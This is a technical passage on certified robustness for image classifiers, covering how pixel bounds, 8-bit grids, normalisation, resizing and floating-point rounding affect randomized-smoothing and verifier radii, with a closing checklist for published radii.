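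The l2 formula remains valid for Gaussian noise restricted to the box, but it needs a different proof. As x moves in a unit direction u, the probability of A changes at a rate of $\mathrm{Cov}(1_A, \langle u, z\rangle)/\sigma^2$, where z is the noisy copy of x and $1_A$ is 1 if the label of z is A and 0 otherwise. For a given $p_A$, the covariance is largest when a plane perpendicular to u separates the classes. Restricting a Gaussian to a convex set cannot increase this maximum. So $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ still changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which is enough to prove the radius. This argument does not cover other kinds of noise.

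### Why the box does not enlarge the Gaussian radius

The smoothing certificate covers all real vectors. For Gaussian noise in l2, the class probabilities at x are not enough to prove a larger radius over images alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for every perturbation δ longer than R, including those for which x + δ is an image, some base classifier has the stated probabilities at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ.

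The failing classifier can differ for each δ, but a certificate has to hold for every classifier it cannot rule out. The only exception is an image that has every other image within distance R. For CIFAR-10, R would have to be at least 27.7, far above the radii in use.

In the four-pixel example, the box-constrained distance of 0.449 can be proved from the weights but not from the probabilities alone. The same probabilities are consistent with a classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction that brightens the two mid-grey pixels equally. Brightening each of them by 0.195 changes that classifier's smoothed label and gives a valid image at a distance of about 0.276, just beyond R.

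The general reason is that Gaussian noise is equally sensitive in every direction. The box blocks some directions, but the worst case is just as bad in those that remain. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) observes that the smoothing bound depends only on the class probability, the noise level and the radius. An image at a corner of the box therefore gets the same radius as a mid-grey image with the same $p_A$.

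Knowing that the base classifier clips its input doesn't allow a larger certified radius when R is small, although the tightness theorem doesn't show this because it assumes no such knowledge. Suppose pixel i can brighten by more than R, and the base classifier returns A exactly when that pixel's value is at most $x_i + R$. This threshold lies between 0 and 1, so clipping never changes the classifier's answer. The probability of A at x is $\Phi(R/\sigma) = p_A$, as required, and brightening the pixel by slightly more than R changes the smoothed label.

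The same construction works for a pixel that can darken. Since every pixel can move by at least 0.5 in one direction, knowing about clipping cannot enlarge any radius below 0.5, or below 1 if the image has a fully black or fully white pixel. At larger radii, no single pixel has enough room to move, and knowing about clipping can help.

Using other facts about the network may improve certificates sooner. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines smoothing with Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz bound can rule out the worst-case classifier in the smoothing proof, because that classifier switches abruptly from one label to the other at a plane.

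### Uniform noise and the l1 norm

In l1, the box does enlarge the radius, even if we know only the class probabilities. Let each pixel receive independent noise drawn uniformly from −s to s. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube of side 2s around x, and those of x + δ fill an identical cube shifted by δ. The two cubes overlap in the fraction

$$\prod_i \Big(1 - \frac{|\delta_i|}{2s}\Big),$$

provided that no pixel moves by more than 2s. In the worst case, the part of the first cube outside the overlap belongs entirely to A, and the part of the second cube outside it belongs entirely to the other class. The probability of A therefore falls by at most one minus the overlap, and the label cannot change as long as

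$$\prod_i \Big(1 - \frac{|\delta_i|}{2s}\Big) > \frac32 - p_A.$$

For a given $\ell_1$ norm, the overlap is smallest when one pixel takes the whole change. With two pixels, $(1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a - b + ab$, which is at least $1 - (a+b)$. Without pixel bounds, the certified radius is therefore $2s(p_A - 1/2)$. For $s = 2$ and $p_A = 0.95$, the radius is $4 \times 0.45 = 1.8$.

But no pixel in an image can move by 1.8. The worst valid perturbation moves as many pixels as possible by 1 and one more pixel by the remainder. Moving two pixels by 1 leaves an overlap of 0.75² = 0.5625, which is still above the required 0.55. A third pixel can then move by 0.089 before the overlap reaches 0.55, so the radius over images is about 2.09.

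The radius is even larger for images without extreme pixel values. A pixel can move by at most the larger of $x_i$ and $1 - x_i$, which is only 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel. The table gives the certified l1 radius for $p_A$ = 0.95.

| Noise range | Any real vector | Images, each pixel moves by at most 1 | Images, starting from uniform mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| s = 2 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 2.25 |
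| s = 4 | 3.60 | 4.49 | 4.63 |

The limit of 1 per pixel makes no difference if the radius is below 1. As s grows, the attacker has to spread the change over more pixels, and the overlap for an l1 norm of r approaches $e^{-r/2s}$. For $p_A$ = 0.95, the gain therefore approaches but never exceeds 33%. Even for $p_A$ close to 1, it stays below 39%.

The effect can look larger for a certificate at a fixed radius. With s = 4, certifying a radius of 4 without pixel bounds requires $p_A$ = 1, which no finite sample can establish. With the limit of 1 per pixel, a $p_A$ just above 0.914 is enough.

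Voracek and Hein report significant improvements from their l1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise. The calculation above also leaves both unchanged, because it uses the box only in the last step, when it converts the probability to a radius. Someone who has saved the class counts from an earlier evaluation can recompute the radii without running the network again.

The larger radius applies only to images. If an attacker can submit arbitrary real vectors, then with s = 2, moving one black pixel to 1.9 reduces the overlap to 0.525, which is too little to guarantee the label, although the l1 distance is below 2.09. Clipping the input before adding the noise restores the guarantee, by the earlier result on clipped classifiers.

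Clipping after adding the noise is a different operation, and if we know that the base classifier does it, we can prove a larger radius in another way. Suppose s is greater than 1. After clipping, the noisy value of a pixel is 0 with probability $(s - x_i)/2s$, 1 with probability $(s - 1 + x_i)/2s$, and otherwise spread evenly between them. Moving the pixel by t multiplies the probability of any of these outcomes by at most $1 + t/(s-1)$. For the whole image, the factor is at most $e^{r/(s-1)}$, where r is the l1 norm of the perturbation. The probability of all the other classes together starts at $1 - p_A$ and grows by at most this factor, so it stays below 1/2 for every r below

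$$(s-1)\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}.$$

With s = 2 and $p_A$ = 0.95, the clipping argument gives a radius of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which is larger than the 2.09 from the overlap over images. This radius also holds for real vectors, because pushing a pixel far out of range cannot make the clipped outcomes any more extreme. Here $p_A$ is measured with clipping, and it may differ from the value without clipping. For smaller $p_A$, the overlap gives the larger radius. At $p_A$ = 0.8, for example, the overlap gives 1.27 and the clipping argument gives 0.92.

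### Measured l1 certificates

Uniform noise was a better choice than the earlier Laplace noise, even without pixel bounds. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) compares the methods by the share of test images that each classified correctly and certified.

| l1 radius | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | ImageNet, Laplace |
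|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 61% | 55% | 48% |
| 1 | 59% | 39% | 49% | 40% |
| 2 | 43% | 16% | 42% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 7% | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | 18% | 3% | 25% | 14% |

These radii are small compared with the l1 budget of 12 that Croce and Hein use for attacks on CIFAR-10. The box should help most at larger radii, because the limit on a single pixel doesn't help at a radius below 1.

Training on noisy images is essential for such results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that uniform smoothing certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 with a network trained on noisy images. Without this training, it certified only 10.2%, close to the roughly 10% that a classifier would get right by always returning the same label.

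The same paper reports 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3 for its own method, compared with 29.2% for uniform noise at radius 3. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation near the image and calculates how the noise passes through it, which takes much less computation than sampling. But the noise is large, and a network can behave quite differently from its linear approximation over such distances. Unless a proof also bounds this error, the radius is only an estimate, and an attack could succeed within it. The gap between 76.1% and 29.2% is therefore weak evidence that exact smoothing certificates could be that much larger.

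### Splitting noise and exact certificates

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces additive noise with a random division of the pixel range. The method cuts the number line at intervals of L, starting from a random offset. It then trims the piece containing a pixel's value to the range from 0 to 1 and uses the centre of the trimmed piece as the noisy value.

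With L = 4, for example, a pixel's range has no cut with probability 3/4, in which case the noisy value is 0.5 regardless of the pixel's brightness. If there is a cut at 0.6, values below it become 0.3 and values above it become 0.8. Every noisy copy is therefore a valid image. Like the truncated noise above, this noise depends on the input, but it has its own proof.

Two values of the same pixel that differ by t produce different noisy values only if a cut falls between them, which happens with probability t/L if t is at most L. The probability that this happens for at least one pixel is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $\|\delta\|_1/L$. If it happens for none, the base classifier receives exactly the same input and returns the same label. The probability of A therefore falls by at most $\|\delta\|_1/L$, and the certified l1 radius is

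$$L\,(p_A - 1/2).$$

For L = 2s, this is the same formula as for uniform noise, so L = 4 and $p_A$ = 0.95 again give 1.8. But the cuts in different pixels don't have to be independent for the sum to bound the probability, so one random number can determine all of them, with a fixed shift for each pixel.

This makes an exact calculation possible for ordinary image files, in which each pixel value is a multiple of 1/255. All cuts between two neighbouring levels separate the same levels, so the program can place them halfway between levels. With L = 4, only 4 × 255 = 1,020 offsets remain. Running the network once for each gives the exact value of $p_A$, whereas sampling takes 100,000 runs and leaves a chance of error. Voráček recommends splitting noise over uniform noise for l1.

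The exact calculation loses most of the gain from the box. If the cuts are independent, the probability that no pixel changes its noisy value is the same product as for the overlapping cubes, and the limit of 1 per pixel raises the radius from 1.8 to 2.09 as before. If one number determines all the cuts, two pixels can have shifts such that their noisy values never both change on the same draw. An attacker who moves each by 0.9 then changes the base classifier's input with probability 0.9/4 + 0.9/4 = 0.45, the same as for moving one pixel by 1.8. Such a pair is usually easy to find among thousands of pixels with different shifts. To get the larger radius for images, a user has to either draw the cuts independently and go back to sampling, or find shifts that rule out such pairs.

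### Adding a certificate at a second image

For Gaussian noise in l2, the box can still help if the program measures the class probabilities at a second point. Suppose the smoothed classifier returns A at an image x′, with certified radius R′, and x′ is at l2 distance D from x. By the triangle inequality, label A is also certified within R′ − D of x. This radius is never larger than the original radius R, because a result that Cohen and colleagues cite in a footnote limits how fast $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change, so R′ is at most R + D.

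The argument changes if x′ differs from x only in pixels that are fully black or fully white in x. In each of these pixels, x′ has moved into the box, and any other image x + δ can only move in the same direction or stay put. The inner product $\langle x' - x, \delta\rangle$ is therefore at least zero, and

$$\|x + \delta - x'\|_2^2 = \|\delta\|_2^2 + D^2 - 2\langle x'-x, \delta\rangle \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + D^2.$$

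Every image within $\sqrt{R'^2 - D^2}$ of x is therefore inside the certified ball around x′. If R is 0.50, D is 0.30 and R′ is 0.65, the triangle inequality gives a radius of only 0.35, but the calculation with the box gives 0.577, which is about 15% larger than R.

This is consistent with the tightness theorem, which assumes we know the probabilities only at x. The second measurement rules out some of the worst-case classifiers. It would not enlarge the radius without the box, because the worst perturbation could then point directly away from x′, a direction in which the box allows no images.

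The method needs a nearby image whose certified radius $R'$ satisfies $R'^2 > R^2 + D^2$, and finding one requires a search and a second set of samples. The program must also split the permitted chance of error between the two estimates. The method can move only pixel values that are fully black or white, so there are many to move in MNIST digits but none in a photograph without such values.

### The l-infinity norm and the number of pixels

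Smoothing is least suited to l-infinity. A perturbation that changes each of d pixel values by ε has an l2 norm of ε√d, so a Gaussian certificate with l2 radius R guarantees only an l-infinity radius of R/√d. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses this conversion to compare smoothing with other methods.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and the usual budget of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. With 100,000 samples, σ must then be at least 0.46, nearly half the pixel range. For an ImageNet image with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, the same budget requires an l2 radius of 12.2 and a σ of at least 3.2. For a fixed ε, σ must grow in proportion to √d while each pixel value stays between 0 and 1, so the signal in each pixel becomes weaker relative to the noise.

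With Gaussian noise and only the class probabilities at x, R/√d is the best possible l-infinity radius for images as well as for unbounded real vectors. For any ε below 0.5, every pixel can move by ε in at least one direction without leaving its bounds, so an attacker can choose such a direction for each pixel. If ε is just above R/√d, the tightness theorem provides a base classifier for which this perturbation succeeds.

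In the best smoothing results listed in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, smoothing certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 25.2% at 8/255. Accuracy without an attack was 78.8% and 52.3%, respectively. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, smoothing certified about 12% of images. At the same budget, the exact verifier and Wong and Kolter's method together certified more than 96% for the network that Croce and colleagues trained with the linear-region penalty and adversarial training.

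Yang et al. prove that no other kind of noise avoids the problem if a certificate uses only the statistics of the labels under random perturbations. For large d, no such method achieves a useful certified accuracy in the $\ell_p$ norm at radii of order $\min(1, d^{1/p - 1/2})$ or above, which for $\ell_\infty$ is order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem describes how the limit scales with d, so it does not directly give a maximum radius for CIFAR-10.

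*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues on the certified l2 radius for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric around zero. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise, where d is the dimension. For Gaussian noise, the bound stays at roughly 5σ in every dimension, because the total length of the noise is about σ√d and the factors of √d cancel. The bound shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise is fixed, which means that each pixel receives less noise as d grows.

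How much noise a classifier can tolerate at higher resolution depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under larger σ. If each pixel becomes a block of four identical ones, averaging the block halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ. The l2 radius and √d both double, so the certified l-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution alone therefore doesn't reduce the l-infinity radius, just as enlarging MNIST digits did not make robust classification harder in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. If the extra pixels carry independent details that the classifier needs, averaging would destroy them, so σ cannot grow in the same way.

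## When a certified radius does not hold for the image file

A certificate over all real vectors near an image also covers the valid images among them. But the radius that a paper reports applies to an image file only under four conditions:

- The radius comes from a proof, not an estimate.
- The proof concerns everything that the deployed program does between reading the file and returning a label.
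- The radius is in the same norm and units as the attacker's change to the file.
- Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic have not made the radius too large.

### A radius estimated from samples

A certificate that divides the margin by its rate of change needs a proven upper bound on that rate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the rate instead. Their score, CLEVER, compares the predicted class c with a wrong class j as follows:

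1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of $f_c - f_j$ at each point, take its dual norm, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This is one of the three families that the maximum of many independent samples can follow in the limit, and it has a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as the rate. The score is $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ divided by the rate, or R if that is smaller.

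The score is a valid radius if the estimated rate is at least the true one, but the procedure does not guarantee this. The samples can easily miss a steep region near the image. In 3,072 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the volume of an l2 ball of radius 5 lies further than 4.98 from its centre, so nearly all the samples are about 5 from the image. Yet the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the CIFAR-10 convolutional network of Weng and colleagues at an average distance of only 0.195.

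Weng and colleagues also checked the score against that attack on ImageNet networks. For Inception-v3, the l2 score was larger than the norm of a successful perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For the other two networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. They note that the excess was fairly small. But a valid certificate would never exceed the norm of a successful perturbation, and the score did so even though nobody was trying to distort it.

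Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}.$$

This staircase function rounds each pixel value up to the next level that an image file can store. It leaves stored images unchanged, so every file keeps its label and an attacker can fool the network as easily as before. But the function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the score rises to its maximum, R.

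CLEVER is meant only for functions whose rate of change has a finite maximum, which a staircase function lacks because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps, which CLEVER's samples miss if the ramps are narrow enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ramps must be extremely narrow, because 512,000 samples of 3,072 pixel values give about 1.6 billion chances to hit one. More broadly, he argues that ordinary numerical errors can also flatten gradients without any warning from the program.

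Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intend CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and it samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside small flat regions. If a designer has put a staircase function in front of the network, CLEVER can apply it when computing the scores but treat it as the identity when computing the gradient.

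One test used a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 without preprocessing to 0.102 after reducing each channel to 3 bits and to 0.115 after JPEG compression, so neither step inflated the score.

This handles the staircase example if the evaluator knows about the staircase, but the score is still an estimate. With the 3-bit reduction, even the exact maximum of the gradients they use would not give a valid radius. The reduction sets the lower bits to zero, so a pixel at level 32 stays at 32, while a pixel at 31 becomes 0. Changing a pixel in the file by one level can therefore change the network's input by 32 levels. The same paper proves a second guarantee that also uses the curvature of the scores, but it estimates the maximum curvature from samples too.

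### Converting the radius to pixel units

An image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most programs rescale them before the network receives them. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) mention two common methods in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*: dividing by 255, and normalising each colour channel with its own mean and standard deviation. Depending on the network, the inputs then range from 0 to 1, −1 to 1, or −3 to 3.

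The second method turns a pixel value $z_i$ between 0 and 1 into

$$u_i = \frac{z_i - \mu_i}{s_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel. The means cancel when we compare two images, so a change of $\delta_i$ in the pixel becomes $\delta_i/s_i$ at the network's input. The table uses made-up means and standard deviations, and the last column shows how far each pixel value can move under a certificate with an l-infinity radius of 0.1 at the network's input.

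| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Change covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.25 | −2 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Green | 0.40 | 0.20 | −2 | 3 | 0.020 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.30 | −1.5 | 1.83 | 0.030 |

The l-infinity radius is therefore 0.02 in pixel units, or about 5 of the 255 steps in an image file. Someone who mistakes 0.1 for the radius in pixel units would expect protection against changes of up to 25 steps.

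For l2, the certificate covers all perturbations with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{s_i^2}} < r.$$

The l2 norm of the change at the network's input is at most the l2 norm of δ divided by the smallest standard deviation, which is 0.2 for the green channel. A certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input therefore guarantees a radius of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in pixel units. The certificate alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because an attacker could put the whole change into one green value. The pixel bounds do not increase this radius, since every green value can move by more than 0.1 in at least one direction.

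Rerunning the verifier in pixel units can give a larger radius. The normalisation is affine, so we can absorb it into the first layer by dividing each weight by the corresponding standard deviation. For a linear classifier with equal weights on one red, one green and one blue value, the l2 radius is then 0.12 instead of 0.1. With randomized smoothing, the radius needs no conversion if the program adds the noise before normalising the image.

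A verifier that enforces pixel bounds also has to convert those bounds to the normalised scale. If it instead limits the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1, it covers only red values between 0.5 and 0.75 and leaves out most images, including any with a black pixel.

Whole-number pixel values can cause the same confusion. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports a certified l2 radius of 333.6 for an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 255, which is 1.31 on the scale from 0 to 1.

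### Resizing before the model

Many programs also resize an image before they classify it. A certificate for the network alone then applies only to the resized image. If resizing multiplies the norm of a change by at most A, a certified radius of r for the resized image guarantees a radius of at least r/A for the file. The table gives 1/A for three simple resizing methods.

| Resizing method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
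|---|---|---|---|
| Average each block of 2 × 2 pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep one pixel from each 2 × 2 block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy each pixel into a 2 × 2 block | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A certified l2 radius of 0.5 at the network's input guarantees a radius of 1.0 for the image file if the program shrinks the image by averaging each 2×2 block into one pixel, but only 0.25 if it enlarges the image by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block.

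Some interpolation methods give certain neighbouring pixels a negative weight to keep edges sharp. With weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction, the absolute weights total 1.25² ≈ 1.56, so an l-infinity change can grow by that factor. A radius of 8/255 for the network then guarantees only about 5/255 for the file. A certificate over images also requires the program to clip any out-of-range values from resizing.

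If the program rounds the resized image to whole levels, each value can change by almost one level more than it would without rounding. In l-infinity, subtracting 1/255 from the radius is enough to account for this. In l2, the extra change for an image with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours could be as large as √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52, and many certified radii are smaller than that. This worst case requires every value to be close to a rounding threshold, but a general guarantee has to cover it.

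### Images with 256 levels

A file with 8 bits per channel can store only 256 brightness levels, so its pixel values belong to the grid $\{0, 1/255, \dots, 1\}^d$. The three sets of inputs are nested:

$$\{0, \tfrac{1}{255}, \dots, 1\}^d \;\subset\; [0,1]^d \;\subset\; \mathbb{R}^d.$$

If ρ_grid is the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the label and produces an image on the grid, then

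$$\rho \le \rho_{\text{box}} \le \rho_{\text{grid}},$$

because each further restriction leaves fewer candidates. A certificate therefore passes down from all real vectors to the box and from the box to the grid, but an adversarial image with fractional levels gives no upper bound on ρ_grid.

Pixel values in an image file are multiples of 1/255, so two different files are at least 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart in l1, l2 and l-infinity. A certificate with a smaller radius is useless for files because it covers only the original. In l-infinity, every distance between files is a multiple of 1/255, so a radius of 0.01, or 2.55 levels, covers changes of up to two levels to each pixel value. The nearest adversarial file is therefore at least three levels away.

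A two-class linear classifier that adds up ten mid-grey pixels, each with weight 1, shows how much the grid can matter. Its margin is 4, with all quantities measured in levels.

| Norm | Nearest adversarial image in the box | Nearest on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.4 levels | 1 level |
| l2 | 1.26 levels | 2 levels |
| l1 | 4 levels | 4 levels |

Without the grid, the smallest l2 and l-infinity attacks darken all ten pixels by 0.4 levels. On the grid, the attacker has to darken at least one pixel by a whole level, and darkening four pixels by one level each is enough. In l1, this attack is no larger than the smallest one without the grid.

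Clipping the input makes ρ and ρ_box equal, but rounding it doesn't make ρ and ρ_grid equal, because rounding can move a vector further from the original image. A pixel moved by half a level may round to a full level, which doubles its distance from the original. Rounding at most doubles each pixel's distance, so a certificate with radius r over files gives the classifier that rounds its input a radius of r/2 over all real vectors.

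### When rounding undoes an attack

In the ten-pixel example, darkening every pixel by 0.45 levels changes the label. But saving the result to an image file rounds every pixel back to its original level, which restores the original label.

This can also happen with real networks. Weng and colleagues report an average l2 distance of 0.212 for the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-50 with the easiest target class. If that figure refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, it is a root-mean-square change of 0.14 levels per value, and plain rounding would restore most values. Bonnet and colleagues say ResNet-18 is so easy to fool that rounding partly destroys the perturbations. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows theoretically and experimentally that plain rounding has a large effect.

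*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* shows that an attacker can choose how to round pixel values so that the image still fools the network. In the simplest version of the method, each value can go to the level just above or just below it. With d values there are 2^d combinations, but a linear approximation of the network near the attacked image lets the attacker choose each value separately, weighing how noticeable the change is against how much it helps keep the wrong label. The attacker then searches for the lowest weight on keeping the wrong label that still fools the network, running the network on each rounded image to check.

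Bonnet and colleagues tested four attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 200 iterations each. One attack, DDN, produces whole-number pixel values by itself, and the other three used the rounding step. The penalties in that step came from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images, so that the adversarial files would also be hard for a detector to recognise. They concluded that steganography helped the attacker more than it helped the defender.

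Simpler repairs can also work. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value to the nearest level and, if this restores the original label, change one value at a time until the attack succeeds again. This search never failed for any of their attacks. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, then adjusts the most influential values.

An attack that fails after plain rounding is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* calls the usual definition of the attacker's problem incorrect because that definition doesn't require integer pixel values. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) treats the rescaling step and the network together as the system under attack, since a real attacker has to submit an image with integer values.

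### A false certificate at a radius of 1.26

The failures so far come from applying a number to the wrong object or treating an estimate as a proof. A certificate can also be false even when the theorem is correct and the units match, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example with a single pixel. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original input. It would always return class 1 in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, so the check can fail.

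They smooth this classifier with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. If the pixel is at 210/255, every noisy copy is the rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise, so the check almost always succeeds. All 100,000 samples return class 1, and the standard procedure certifies an l2 radius of 1.26. But if the pixel is black, only about 46% of the noisy copies pass, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0. The two inputs are 210/255 ≈ 0.82 apart, well within the certified radius. A pixel at 200/255, only ten levels below 210/255, also gets class 0.

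The smoothing proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of nearby inputs. On a computer, adding noise to two different pixel values produces partly different sets of numbers, and the classifier can detect the difference. Across thousands of pixels, these differences add up until the noisy copies of two similar images barely overlap.

Voráček and Hein extend the example to CIFAR-10 by applying the check to all 3,072 values of one test image. With noise of standard deviation 1, the certified radius at that image is 3.81. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by one level moves the image an l2 distance of less than 0.09, but it reduces the share of noisy copies that pass the check to at most 20%. They repeat this for every test image.

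They then combine the checks into one classifier that divides CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. It recognises noisy copies of the test images and labels them correctly, and labels everything else by the brightness of the first pixel value. Its certified accuracy is 100% at an l2 radius of 3, although every test image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

The adversarial example in their proof changes the first value by 240 levels, which usually puts it outside the box. But the first value only has to cross the middle of the pixel range, which is always possible within the bounds. In the one-pixel example, both inputs are valid levels in an image file. Restricting the attacker to the box or the grid therefore doesn't make the certificate true.

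The repair treats rounding as part of the classifier. The program rounds each noisy value to a grid that has the same spacing as the pixel levels and extends far enough beyond 0 and 1 to hold nearly all the noise. It draws the rounded noise directly, by comparing random 64-bit integers with a table of thresholds computed in advance with high precision, because adding Gaussian noise and then rounding would bring back the errors. The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including one that rounds its input first, so the radius is valid again. In the one-pixel example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, below the true distance of 0.82.

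With the repair, the share of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images certified at each radius differed from the standard method's by at most one percentage point. This gives no sign that the standard method fails badly on these ordinary networks, but it doesn't prove that the method's certificates are sound. The risk is greatest when the person who supplies the model also benefits from a high certified radius, since linear layers and ReLUs are enough to build a classifier whose certified radius is falsely high.

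### Attacks on the last digits of a radius

Jin and colleagues attack certificates without changing the model. A program can compute the certified radius of a linear classifier as the margin divided by the norm of the weights. If rounding makes the result slightly too large, the reported radius exceeds the true distance to the decision boundary by a small amount. Their attack starts with a perturbation towards the boundary whose length is the reported radius, then tries thousands of others that differ from it only in the last stored digits. It succeeds if one of them changes the label and its norm does not exceed the reported radius.

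Rounding also affects the computed norm of the perturbation. The weak threat model uses the norm as computed in ordinary arithmetic, while the strong model uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true norm.

| Classifier and certificate | Threat model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | weak | about 50% |
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | strong | about 5% |
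| Linear MNIST classifiers, exact formula | weak | up to 23.2% |
| Linear MNIST classifiers, exact formula | strong | up to 0.16% |
| MNIST network, β-CROWN verifier | weak | 2.6% |
| Ordinarily trained MNIST network, mixed-integer verifier | weak | 15.8% |

The correct rate is zero in every row. The drop between the two threat models suggests that many successes in the weak model depend on an error in the perturbation's norm, not only in the radius.

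Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.1% against randomized smoothing, but sampling error is a more likely cause than rounding. With the same noise, the rate fell to 4.8% when they used 10,000 samples instead of 100, and extra samples don't reduce rounding errors.

These violations can be tiny. For the MNIST digit with a radius of 333.6, the adversarial perturbation is smaller than the radius only in the 13th decimal place. Pixel bounds don't exclude such examples, because the box contains vectors on both sides of a decision boundary that passes through it. The 8-bit grid probably excludes most of them, since saving the image removes the digits the attack depends on. But this doesn't prove that the certificate holds for files, and it doesn't affect Voráček and Hein's example.

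Subtracting a fixed constant from the radius does not make it safe for every model, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose computed radius is too large by about 1,000, although its inputs are in the billions, far larger than the pixel values of ordinary images.

Their remedy is to replace each number in the calculation with an interval that contains the true value. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and it reports the lower end of the radius's interval. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero in both threat models. They did not test the remedy on neural networks. It also covers only rounding errors in computing the radius. A deployed network can still make rounding errors when it labels a perturbed image, so a complete proof has to bound those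 too.

### Checklist for a published radius

1. **Find the proof.** A CLEVER score or a failed attack is not a certificate. For randomized smoothing, note the permitted chance of error.
2. **Identify the classifier.** Check whether the proof includes normalisation, resizing and rounding. With smoothing, the guarantee is for the smoothed label and not for the network's own.
3. **Check the allowed inputs.** If the proof covers only images, the deployed program has to clip or reject other inputs.
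4. **Convert to pixel units.** If the radius refers to normalised inputs, multiply it by the smallest standard deviation. If it refers to levels from 0 to 255, divide it by 255.
5. **Compare the radius with 1/255.** Any smaller radius covers no other image file.
6. **Ask how the program handled rounding errors.** This matters most if the radius is very close to the distance of a known attack, or if you do not trust the supplier of the model.
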